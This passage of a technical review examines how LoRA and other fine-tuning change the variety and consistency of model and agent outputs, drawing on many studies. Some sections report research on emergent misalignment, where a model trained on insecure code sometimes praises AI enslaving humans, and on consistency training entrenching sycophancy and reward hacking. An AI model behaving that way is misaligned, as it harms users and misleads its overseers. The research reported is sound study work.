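One pattern can thus make the model nearly certain, completely undecided, or nearly certain of the opposite decision. The multiplier varies with the text, so a single adapter could narrow the range of answers to some claims and widen it for others. Adapters on deeper matrices act less directly because later layers transform the change before it reaches the scores, but their rank still limits only the weight change, not the entropy.

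### How the training answers set the direction

In SFT, if p(y) is the share of answer y among the examples for a request and q(y) is the model's probability, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy of the examples, H(p), does not depend on the model, so perfect training would bring the KL divergence to zero and give the outputs the same entropy as the examples.

If training could adjust each score directly, a small step would change it in proportion to p(y) − q(y), the output's share of the training examples minus the probability the model gives it. When every example approves the claim, the changes for "approve", "refer" and "reject" are proportional to +0.33, −0.24 and −0.09. These changes shrink as "approve" gains probability but never reach zero, so longer training keeps narrowing the outputs. When 40 percent of the examples approve, 40 percent refer and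 20 percent reject, the changes are proportional to −0.27, +0.16 and +0.11. They reach zero once the model matches those shares, and two runs then agree only 36 percent of the time, down from 51 percent.

Most datasets have just one answer per request, but if similar requests have different answers and the model can't distinguish the requests, it still learns the range of answers and how often each occurs. Its outputs become less varied when the answers share a template, or when it trains on the data enough times to memorize the answers.

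### Varied answers widened Mistral's outputs

*Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) trained a rank-8 adapter on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to teach it the variety of human language. The training data came from 55 short texts in which about 40 people had guessed each next word, with every guess included as a separate example. The entropy of the model's next-word predictions rose substantially, and the model produced more of the different words that people had chosen.

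The researchers also measured the distance between the model's word frequencies and the human ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 0 means the two distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Training data for Mistral-7B-Instruct | Distance from human guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.812 |
| The word that actually came next | 0.805 |
| The most common guess | 0.563 |
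| All guesses | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human group, for comparison | 0.443 |

Most of the improvement came from learning which word people guess most often. Keeping all the guesses brought a further gain of 0.064, about half the gap between the model and the human benchmark.

GPT-2, a much smaller base model for which Groot and colleagues describe no adapter, also moved closer to the human guesses, but its entropy fell slightly, so the same data can widen one model's output distribution and narrow another's. The loss formula predicts this difference if GPT-2's predictions were initially too spread out and Mistral's too narrow.

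The more varied outputs were also less accurate. On 55 factual prompts with a single right answer, the share of Mistral's samples that matched it fell from 0.590 to 0.127. Training on varied guesses was probably not the main cause, because training on only the word that actually came next lowered the share to 0.229. Both versions were trained on a small set of ordinary prose, which alone may have weakened the model's tendency to answer questions. A developer who wants one adapter to produce both varied prose and consistent factual answers would need to train it on examples of each.

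### Uniform answers and a collapse at rank one

*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, October 2026), a study of AI tutors, found the opposite. In the study, models planned five learning activities for a fictional student. Each activity required five decisions, such as how much support to give, with four options for each. A plan's score was the average of separate ratings for each decision. The student's situation stayed the same throughout, so a plan got the highest score by repeating the best option for each decision in all five activities.

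The researchers trained adapters of rank 1, 4, 8 and 16 for the open model Qwen3-32B on 589 such plans. Every training plan repeated its choices, so the entropy within each plan was zero. At all four ranks, the trained models also produced fully repetitive plans in every case tested, including 200 new ones. Before training, the model's most common option for a decision filled only about half of the five places, and none of its plans was fully repetitive. Four other adapters, trained on plans that corrected one kind of decision and left the rest varied, avoided this collapse in variation.

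The variety within a plan collapsed, but Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz did not report whether repeated requests gave the same plan. A model could choose "iterative practice" five times on one run and "contextual bridging" five times on the next, producing two completely different plans with no variety within either.

The model's answers did narrow across students after fine-tuning. For one decision, the kind of cognitive task, the fine-tuned model chose iterative practice for all 200 new students, although the task called for different answers for different students. The original model had used four options. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, close to what a random choice would earn, while the average score over all decisions rose from 0.30 to 0.42.

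At every rank, 75 to 93 percent of the weight change, measured by its squared size, was in the last matrix, the one in the rank-one example above. On 30 of the training cases, 748 of the adapter's 750 explanations came verbatim from a bank of 100 phrases in the training data. Thirty-one trained educators rated the plans for these cases at 3.03 out of 5, down from 4.46 for the plans of the commercial model the study had first audited. The generic explanations may account for part of that drop. The researchers trained each version only once, but random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a complete collapse at all four ranks.

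### Does LoRA keep more variety than full fine-tuning?

In an early comparison, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming examples with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They generated 50 solutions to each of several short programming problems and counted how many of the texts were distinct. The base model produced the most distinct texts, the fully fine-tuned model the fewest, and the LoRA model fell in between. The order was the same for correct and incorrect solutions.

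The researchers call the count a coarse measure because it treats two programs that differ only in formatting as different. Another difficulty is that an adapter that has learned less stays closer to the base model. After four passes through the data, the rank-16 adapter solved 35.8 percent of the problems and the rank-64 adapter 41.7 percent, compared with a peak of 49.7 percent for full fine-tuning.

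The rank-256 adapter avoids that difficulty because it reached 49.8 percent. Those scores came from sampling at temperature 0.2. When Biderman and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.8, full fine-tuning did better with fewer than 64 attempts per problem, and the two did equally well with 64 or more. This fits the idea that LoRA had left more probability on alternative programs, which appear more often at a higher temperature. But these alternatives did not help LoRA solve more problems, even with 256 attempts.

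Steele (2026) measured the probabilities directly in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*. Steele trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some of the sentence pairs, 100 people had given judgments.

| Method | Mean entropy (maximum 1.10) | Mean probability of the top label | Accuracy on new pairs |
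|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 54% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 61% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.96 | 67% |

Full fine-tuning made the classifier far more certain than LoRA did, but the adapters may have been undertrained. Steele used the same learning rate for every method, whereas Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times as high as full fine-tuning's. The entropy figures also come from one model and one random seed, and they average over both pairs on which people agreed and pairs on which they disagreed.

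Steele also reports that the fully fine-tuned model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of only 0.018. That figure can't describe the new pairs, because a model with a mean confidence of 96 percent and a gap that small must be right at least 94 percent of the time, and this model was right less often on those pairs. The figure probably describes pairs the model had trained on, so much of the extra certainty may be memorization.

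The low rank may itself limit memorization. During training, the adapters' loss rose on pairs the human judges disagreed on, while it generally fell on clear pairs. Full fine-tuning lowered the loss on both kinds of pair. At rank 4, the loss on the disputed pairs still rose when the full spread of human judgments replaced the majority label. An adapter may therefore fail to reproduce the spread in its data, although the low learning rate could again be partly responsible.

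*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, found that well-tuned LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized post-training datasets. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank-1 LoRA matched it. The comparison covered losses and rewards but not output variety. Still, if a rank-1 adapter can reach the same reward, low rank evidently does not prevent it from concentrating probability on rewarded answers. Any variety that remains after LoRA training may be the result of undertraining.

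### Changes outside the training task

An adapter trained for one task can also alter the answers to other requests. Researchers usually measure this as forgetting, meaning a loss of ability on unrelated tasks. Forgetting differs from a change in output variation, but both show that the model behaves differently from the original.

Biderman and colleagues tested forgetting with three sets of commonsense and science questions. After training on programming examples, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 and the model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 0.509. After training on mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for a rank-256 adapter.

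Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both methods were equally accurate on the new task. But with RoBERTa and a rank-8 adapter, high learning rates made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task had no clear relation to forgetting.

To explain this, Shuttleworth and colleagues split each weight matrix into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions unlike any of the originals, which they call intruder dimensions. In the RoBERTa experiment, models with more intruder dimensions forgot more (rank correlation 0.97).

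Weakening the intruders showed that they partly caused the forgetting. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, the researchers cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Intruders also accumulate over successive tasks. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning did. An operator with several tasks is therefore safer keeping a separate adapter for each and loading the one needed.

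### Can LoRA replace a KL penalty?

LoRA can't always replace the KL penalty in RLHF, because low rank restricts the direction of a weight change but not its size. Some researchers have suggested that it could, since LoRA often stays closer to the original model, and Biderman and colleagues repeat this suggestion from earlier work without testing it. In the rank-one example, however, a multiplier of −5 makes the insurance model almost always pick the option that was originally least likely. The KL divergence from the original is then 2.30, and the largest possible value for these three options is 2.41.

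Adapters trained for a different purpose provide a practical test. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was writing. They attached a detector to Llama-3.1-8B's internal state and trained it together with LoRA adapters. The loss was

L = (1 − λ) L_detector + λ L_KL

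where L_KL is the KL divergence between the adapted model's outputs and the original's. At λ = 0 the objective rewards only good detection and ignores what the model writes. Even so, the unregularized adapters changed the output distribution substantially. Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some lightly regularized adapters made the model more willing to admit uncertainty, which is a change of substance as well as wording.

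With λ at 0.5, the KL divergence was only 0.0046. If that is an average per token in nats, it is about as large as the change from a 50/50 choice between two tokens to a 55/45 choice. The explicit penalty did little harm to detection, and the detector still scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judging model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's 52.8 percent of the time.

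The experiment did not involve RLHF, but it is a strong counterexample to the idea that low rank keeps a model's outputs from changing. The outputs changed even though the training objective did not require it. RLHF rewards some outputs over others, so an RLHF adapter should be more likely to change them. Keeping the penalty is also convenient with LoRA, because switching off the adapter restores the reference model and the developer doesn't need a second copy.

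### Unwanted answers in only some samples

Some side effects appear in only a fraction of the answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the training requests said the insecure code was for a security class.

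The same researchers found a weaker version of the effect in open models that they trained with rank-32 adapters. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced it with a single rank-one adapter and with full fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore not the cause, and reducing the rank to one does not prevent the effect. A rank-one adapter has little effect on an unrelated request only if the multiplier a · h in the rank-one formula is close to zero for that request, and nothing in the narrow training data ensures that.

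Such training can make a model more consistent on its task and less predictable elsewhere. If a model that always answered a question acceptably now gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time, the chance that two answers are both acceptable or both harmful falls from 100 to 68 percent. A tester who samples five answers has a 33 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. At temperature 0, the tester might never see the harmful answer, although users at higher temperatures would.

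## Can a model be trained to give the same answer to the same question?

Training can make a model's answers more consistent, and it works best for their layout. It is harder to keep the content the same when a question is reworded, and harder still to get an agent to take the same steps twice. Training that rewards only agreement can also make a model repeat its mistakes more consistently, because consistent answers aren't necessarily correct.

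### Fixing the format

Layout is easy to teach because every training example can have the same one. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned textbook exercises from an engineering course into 360 questions with reference answers. Every answer had the headings Solution, Method and Teaching Points. They used 270 of the examples to train adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 for two instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and kept 54 for testing.

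Lu and colleagues report that this template became more stable at both model sizes after training. The answers also moved closer to the reference answers. The rank-16 adapters raised the score on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, by 0.076 on the smaller model and 0.087 on the larger one.

The template check only detects the headings, so an answer with a wrong derivation can pass it. Lu and colleagues state that their measures do not establish mathematical correctness or better reasoning. They generated one answer per question with sampling switched off, so the study tests whether the layout stays the same from one question to the next, not whether a repeated question gets the same solution. They asked every model for teaching points but, as the paper describes the instructions, not for the other two headings, so instructions covering all three might have achieved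 part of the gain.

### Teaching a model to ignore the wording

To train a model to answer reworded questions consistently, a developer needs examples that pair different wordings of a question with the same answer. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to produce such examples in four steps in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*.

1. GPT-4 rewrites a question in four ways, using synonyms, different word forms, a different sentence structure or different conjunctions.
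2. It answers each version.
3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. It sees each version again, with the short answers and the original correct answer as options, and picks the one that seems most correct.

The researchers then used the questions and chosen answers to train Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The small training set came from 90 percent of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and the large one added 3,000 questions from three other datasets. For comparison, they also trained both models without Chain of Guidance data.

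The table shows how consistent the answers were across different versions of a question. The score is the average probability, according to a classifier, that one answer follows from another.

| Training | Llama 2, small set | Llama 3, small set | Llama 2, large set | Llama 3, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| LoRA | 0.232 | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| LoRA with Chain of Guidance | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
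| Full fine-tuning | 0.388 | 0.501 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| Full fine-tuning with Chain of Guidance | 0.421 | 0.531 | 0.374 | 0.365 |

Raj and colleagues say their fine-tuned models are "more than twice as consistent" as the originals. On this score, only one of the eight models trained with Chain of Guidance, Llama 3 fully fine-tuned on the small set, improved that much. On a second score, from a classifier that detects paraphrases, full fine-tuning on the large set also more than doubled consistency. LoRA with Chain of Guidance never doubled either score, and its gains in the table range from 22 to 56 percent.

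Chain of Guidance itself added about 0.03 in seven of the eight comparisons and 0.07 in the other. Fine-tuning without it produced most of the improvement in the fully fine-tuned models. The results may understate how well LoRA works, because the researchers used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, and LoRA needed a much higher one in tests by Biderman and colleagues.

Some of the increase in scores may also come from shorter answers rather than more consistent ones. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their measures give long answers low scores even when the meaning matches. When people checked the answers of Llama 2 with LoRA, both answers in a pair were correct 32.6 percent of the time before training, 32.5 percent after ordinary LoRA training and 34.7 percent with Chain of Guidance. Raj and colleagues report no such check for the fully fine-tuned models, whose scores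 rose the most.

After full fine-tuning on TruthfulQA alone, the models were also much more consistent on the other three question sets. With LoRA, Llama 2 became slightly less consistent on them and Llama 3 slightly more. But full fine-tuning also did more damage to other abilities. Raj and colleagues found a significant loss on only one standard benchmark, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but they describe the models fully fine-tuned on the large set as unusable for a number of other tasks. They therefore recommend using Chain of Guidance with LoRA, despite the smaller gain in consistency.

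The method also depends on a strong teacher. LoRA training raised Llama 3 8B's consistency from 0.216 to 0.270 when GPT-4 generated the small training set, but only to 0.225 when Llama 3 8B generated it. Raj did the work while at the AI company Vijil, where a co-author also worked, so a vendor was testing its own method. The TruthfulQA test set had only about 80 questions, so differences of 0.03 are uncertain.

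Paraphrases that are likely to cause mistakes may be more useful for training than ordinary ones. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reword factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but another model got them wrong. They then used the reworded questions for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and tested it on up to eight versions of each question.

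| SimpleQuestions (factual questions) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all versions | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| Questions answered correctly in every version | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Questions answered correctly in at least one version | 38.3% | 35.4% |

The three rows resemble average success, pass^k and pass@k, but are measured over different wordings of a question instead of repeated attempts. Accuracy rose by a quarter, but the share of questions answered correctly in every wording nearly tripled, so most of the accuracy gain is from consistency rather than new knowledge. The model now fails every wording of some questions that it previously answered correctly in at least one wording.

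The pattern was the same when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the test paraphrases, so Qwen3-8B had not just adapted to one paraphraser's style. On a second dataset, PopQA, the share of questions answered correctly in every version rose from 3.8 to 8.1 percent. Yu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Their main comparison is only between the trained and untrained models, so it does not show whether the model learns more from hard paraphrases than from ordinary ones.

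### Rewarding agreement directly

SFT teaches consistency by example, whereas reinforcement learning can make agreement part of the reward. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* tests this with GRPO on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a LoRA adapter. The training requests asked for advice about jobs and investments. They came in pairs that differed only in whether the user was male or female. The model wrote three answers to each version, and the reward was

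R = αH + βF

H stands for informativeness and is the entropy of the symbols in the answer's text, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. F stands for consistency and is higher when answers to the two versions have similar entropy. The weights α and β add to 1.

This reward doesn't measure whether two answers mean the same thing, because the entropy depends only on how often each symbol occurs. "This policy covers fire but not flood" and "This policy covers flood but not fire" contain exactly the same words and letters, so they would get the highest possible consistency score, even though only the second policy would cover a customer whose house had flooded.

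The results are also weak on the study's own measure. Before training, the average entropy of job advice was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women, and afterward it was 4.56 for both. For investment advice, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. The paper describes the original differences as significant, but its tests give p-values of 0.07 and 0.16, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Of the 51 questions it lists, three showed a significant difference before training and two did afterward, which is no more than the two or three that chance alone would produce.

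The experiment therefore offers little evidence that the advice itself became more consistent. It also covers only differences in stated gender, not paraphrases in general. The paper acknowledges both limits and suggests measuring semantic similarity and factual overlap in future work.

### Training an agent to take the same steps

An agent has more ways to be inconsistent, because an early difference can change everything that follows. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, at the software company SAP, score how far two runs from the same starting point diverge. At each turn, GPT-4.1 compares the two actions. The disagreement d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The divergence is the expected value of

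d_0 + 0.8d_1 + 0.8²d_2 + …

so early disagreements count more than late ones. A small neural network learns to predict this total from the conversation so far. Its prediction then serves as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for reaching points from which its future runs should agree.

The score can be computed without known correct answers, but it can penalize harmless differences. In the paper's example, one run books a hotel and then a flight, while another books the flight first, and both end with a confirmed trip. Their actions contradict each other on the first two turns and agree on the third, so the two runs score a total of 1.8 out of 5.

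Abichandani and colleagues tested the method on airline customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on general software tasks from ToolSandbox. They ran each agent eight times per task and measured how much progress it made and how quickly. The table shows the coefficient of variation of that measure (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

| Training | ToolSandbox, 3B | ToolSandbox, 7B | τ²-bench, 3B | τ²-bench, 7B |
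|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.38 | 1.32 | 0.78 |
| Reward for low token entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| SFT on expert runs | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Reward for low divergence | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

For the 3-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, the divergence reward cut the coefficient of variation by 30.9 percent. But the coefficient also falls when average progress rises and the spread stays the same, and average progress rose from 0.200 to 0.274. Multiplying each average by its coefficient gives a standard deviation of about 0.26 before training and 0.25 after. The calculation is rough because the coefficients are averages over tasks, but it suggests that most of the reduction came from better performance. On ToolSandbox, the same calculation for the 3B model gives a much larger fall in standard deviation, from 0.24 to 0.15.

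SFT was less dependable. It made the 7B model's progress steadier on τ²-bench and less steady on ToolSandbox, although it helped the 3B model on both benchmarks.

Rewarding low token entropy did not reliably make behavior more consistent either. It helped the 3B model greatly on ToolSandbox but made the 7B model's progress there more variable. In GPT-4.1's direct comparison of the 7B model's actions, however, disagreement between runs fell by 40 percent. Results may have varied more despite the more similar actions because a small remaining difference can decide whether a task succeeds.

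The divergence reward failed for the 7B model on τ²-bench. The coefficient rose by 14.2 percent, while disagreement between runs, measured directly, barely changed (0.873 before and 0.875 after). On one task, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354, so the agent became steadier mainly by failing more often. Abichandani and colleagues accept that their reward can reinforce unsuccessful behavior.

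In principle, an agent that always sends the same useless reply would get a perfect score. The researchers think this did not happen because they started from agents that already made some progress. Rewarding progress as well could guard against this, but it made the results worse in their test on ToolSandbox. Giving progress 80 percent of the weight raised the 7B model's coefficient from 0.28 to 0.42 and lowered its performance. They suspect that progress came too late in each run to be a useful signal for the earlier turns.

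Each benchmark had only eight test tasks, so one unusual task can noticeably change the averages. In four further tests with newer Qwen models, the coefficient fell by 3 to 20 percent, so a modest benefit is more credible than the largest figures.

### When agreement preserves a fault

The main objection to consistency training is that it can entrench bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models to have a known fault, applied one of seven kinds of consistency training with LoRA adapters, and then measured the fault again. One method draws three answers and trains the model on the one in which it is most confident. Another trains the model to keep its answer to a neutral question when the user adds a leading opinion.

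The research covered four faults. Sycophancy is agreeing with users who are wrong, in this case about arithmetic. Reward hacking is exploiting loopholes in a test instead of doing the task. Emergent misalignment is giving harmful answers outside the training task. The fourth fault was reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews.

| Fault | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
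|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Misleading clues | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the Llama 3.1 base models, but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani attribute this difference to RLHF, but any part of the post-training could have caused it.

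Training a model on its own majority answer favors whatever it already does most often, which can strengthen a fault. Suppose a model confirms a user's wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and a developer trains it on the majority view among three of its own answers. The majority is wrong 65 percent of the time. If the model learns that rate and the developer repeats the process, the next majority is wrong 72 percent of the time. If the model had started at 40 percent, the same two rounds would have lowered the rate to 35 and then 28 percent.

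The experiments only partly fit this explanation. Africa and Mani also trained each model on a single one of its own answers to each question, without any selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Keeping the most confident of three answers raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. Retraining a model on its own text therefore seems to reduce reward hacking even without any pressure to agree, while selecting or revising the answers increases sycophancy.

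Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks took many forms. Their numerical evidence for this is indirect, because it measures how much two models differ from each other rather than how stable either one is when the wording changes. Answers from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

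The faults were artificial, and Africa and Mani note that earlier studies of ordinary models found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Those models usually gave good answers to neutral questions, so training them to repeat those answers helped. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer has not checked what the model already does. In a separate test, compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113. This suggests a wider problem, although further fine-tuning of any kind might have caused some of the increase.

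Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy through supervised training or RLHF before training for consistency. They also warn that choosing from more candidate answers does not necessarily make the result safer. Sycophancy rose even when a separate reward model chose the training answers. They advise testing for harmful behavior after consistency training, on a model of the size that users will get. In their exploratory runs, consistency training increased reward hacking in 70-billion-parameter models but reduced it in smaller ones.

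## Do post-trained models and agents succeed more consistently?

Average success has risen much faster than consistency over the past two years of model releases. The best agents now solve many tasks on every run, but they solve many others on only some runs. These results show what users get, but they provide little evidence of what RLHF contributed, because released models have had several kinds of post-training.

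### Two years of releases

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest date from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times, with tasks drawn from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong reference answers.

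If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four of the five have the same outcome, and 0.04 if only three do. The agent's overall score is the average over tasks. The researchers also compared the agent's actions and resource use from run to run.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents chose similar kinds of actions on each run but took them in different orders. Some of that contrast comes from how the two were measured, since reordering the actions changes only the sequence, while changing the mix of actions changes both.

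Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, how well the agent copes with faults and changed wording, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both.

The models got better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they did not get noticeably better at predicting which tasks they would fail, and some of the most recent models got worse at this. An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs that second ability.

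### Why a better agent can score as less consistent

Repeated failure raises the consistency score as much as repeated success, so an agent can improve and still score lower. For example, an agent that solves 30 of 100 tasks every time and never solves the rest would score higher than a successor that solves 60 every time and the other 40 half the time.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.30 | 0.80 |
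| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The new agent is the better choice for anyone who needs five successes in a row. Repeated success can therefore improve faster than consistency, even when consistency rises slowly.

The same arithmetic may explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A small model that never solves the hard tasks would get a high consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for some models that were more consistent on harder tasks, but for the difference between small and large models, they suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

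The sampling settings also favored some of the older models. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which switched off sampling randomness for GPT-4 Turbo. Reasoning models don't let users change the temperature, so the newer ones ran at the provider's default and probably still sampled randomly. Reasoning models were still more reliable overall, but they were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench, where the difference in settings could have hidden an improvement.

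These problems weaken the comparison between releases, but the agents were still inconsistent. Given five attempts at each task, they solved many more tasks at least once than they solved every time.

### Tasks that fail sometimes and tasks that always fail

Separating tasks that a model sometimes fails from those it always fails shows what an operator can gain from another attempt. Besides their ten-run test of GPT-5, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran several models three times on each computer task in the OSWorld benchmark. For those runs, they report average success and the share of tasks solved every time, which together limit how many tasks could have been solved only sometimes and how many never.

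| Agent | Average success | Solved in all 3 runs | Solved in 1 or 2 runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 14–27% | 12–25% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 18–37% | 18–36% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 23–45% | 19–42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33% | 22% | 16–32% | 46–62% |

The more accurate agents also had more tasks that they solved on every attempt. If Claude had a 70 percent chance of solving each task, it would solve only about 35 percent of them three times in a row, so most of its successes must be on tasks it solves dependably. But an agent looks more dependable over three runs than over ten. If it succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts at a task, it has a 73 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

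The table compares models that ran under different conditions. GPT-5 ran at temperature 1, which its interface requires, while the default for the other models was 0.7. GPT-5 also got its set of possible actions from a software framework called Agent S3, while models with their own setup ran on OSWorld's standard scripts.

Removing sampling randomness did not make the models succeed reliably. The researchers ran three open models at temperature 0, using software that also prevents the rounding differences caused by processing requests in different groups. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks on only some runs, presumably because small differences in what appeared on the screen led them to act differently.

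Such differences can matter even when they are cosmetic. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed how the environment looked but not how it worked, the share of tasks that Claude solved every time fell from 61 to 56 percent. GPT-5's share fell from 45 to 42 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi's barely changed.

Clearer instructions helped all three of these larger models. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, the share of tasks solved every time rose from 45 to 58 percent for GPT-5, from 61 to 67 percent for Claude, and from 36 to 38 percent for Kimi. So some of the original failures were reasonable readings of a vague request, and more training on such requests might not fix them. But the rewritten instructions drew on the grading scripts, so they gave the agents more detail about the desired result than an ordinary user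 might.

### When almost every model makes the same mistake

Some failures recur across runs and even across models from different companies. *DMAIC-Bench*, published in October 2026, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, on analytical work based on factory quality control. Each agent had to check whether its data justified the next step. For example, if a measuring instrument gave unrepeatable readings, the agent should not analyze their variation.

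The tasks came in pairs that posed the same decision with different data, so continuing was right in one version and wrong in the other. The agents were right 92 percent of the time when they should continue but only 19 percent of the time when they should stop or change course. Ten of the 13 models never took the correct route on the 18 tasks that called for a detour.

The agents usually had the necessary information. In 272 decisions where they should not have continued, they had correctly reported the result of the check, yet they took the wrong route in 201 of them. An agent with this habit may behave very consistently, so rerunning it would rarely produce a correct decision.

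Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop changed the results unevenly. The highest-scoring agent's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23 to 79 percent, but its accuracy when it should continue fell from 82 to 67 percent. The other 12 agents stayed below 50 percent on decisions to stop or change course. One prompt may therefore shift a tendency that repeated sampling would not change, but it may also lead an agent to stop or change course when it should continue.

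The scoring was strict: running a forbidden calculation was an error even if the agent left it out of its report. Quality-control experts who reviewed reports from 11 of the agents estimated that 47 percent of the relevant decisions relied on invalid evidence (uncertainty range 31 to 61 percent). Even that lower figure is far too high to attribute to occasional bad luck in sampling.

### Do longer reasoning and more actions make errors less consistent?

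Hägele and colleagues measured the share of error due to variance in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They used questions from GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and a set about AI safety. On SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed.

The variance share was higher for groups of questions on which the model's reasoning was longer on average. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agents took.

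Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were less consistent, meaning that variance made up a larger share of the error. Because the error rates were similar, the larger share also implies more variance in absolute terms.

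Model size had a less regular effect. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU. The larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the researchers call the second trend noisy. The larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of a smaller total error.

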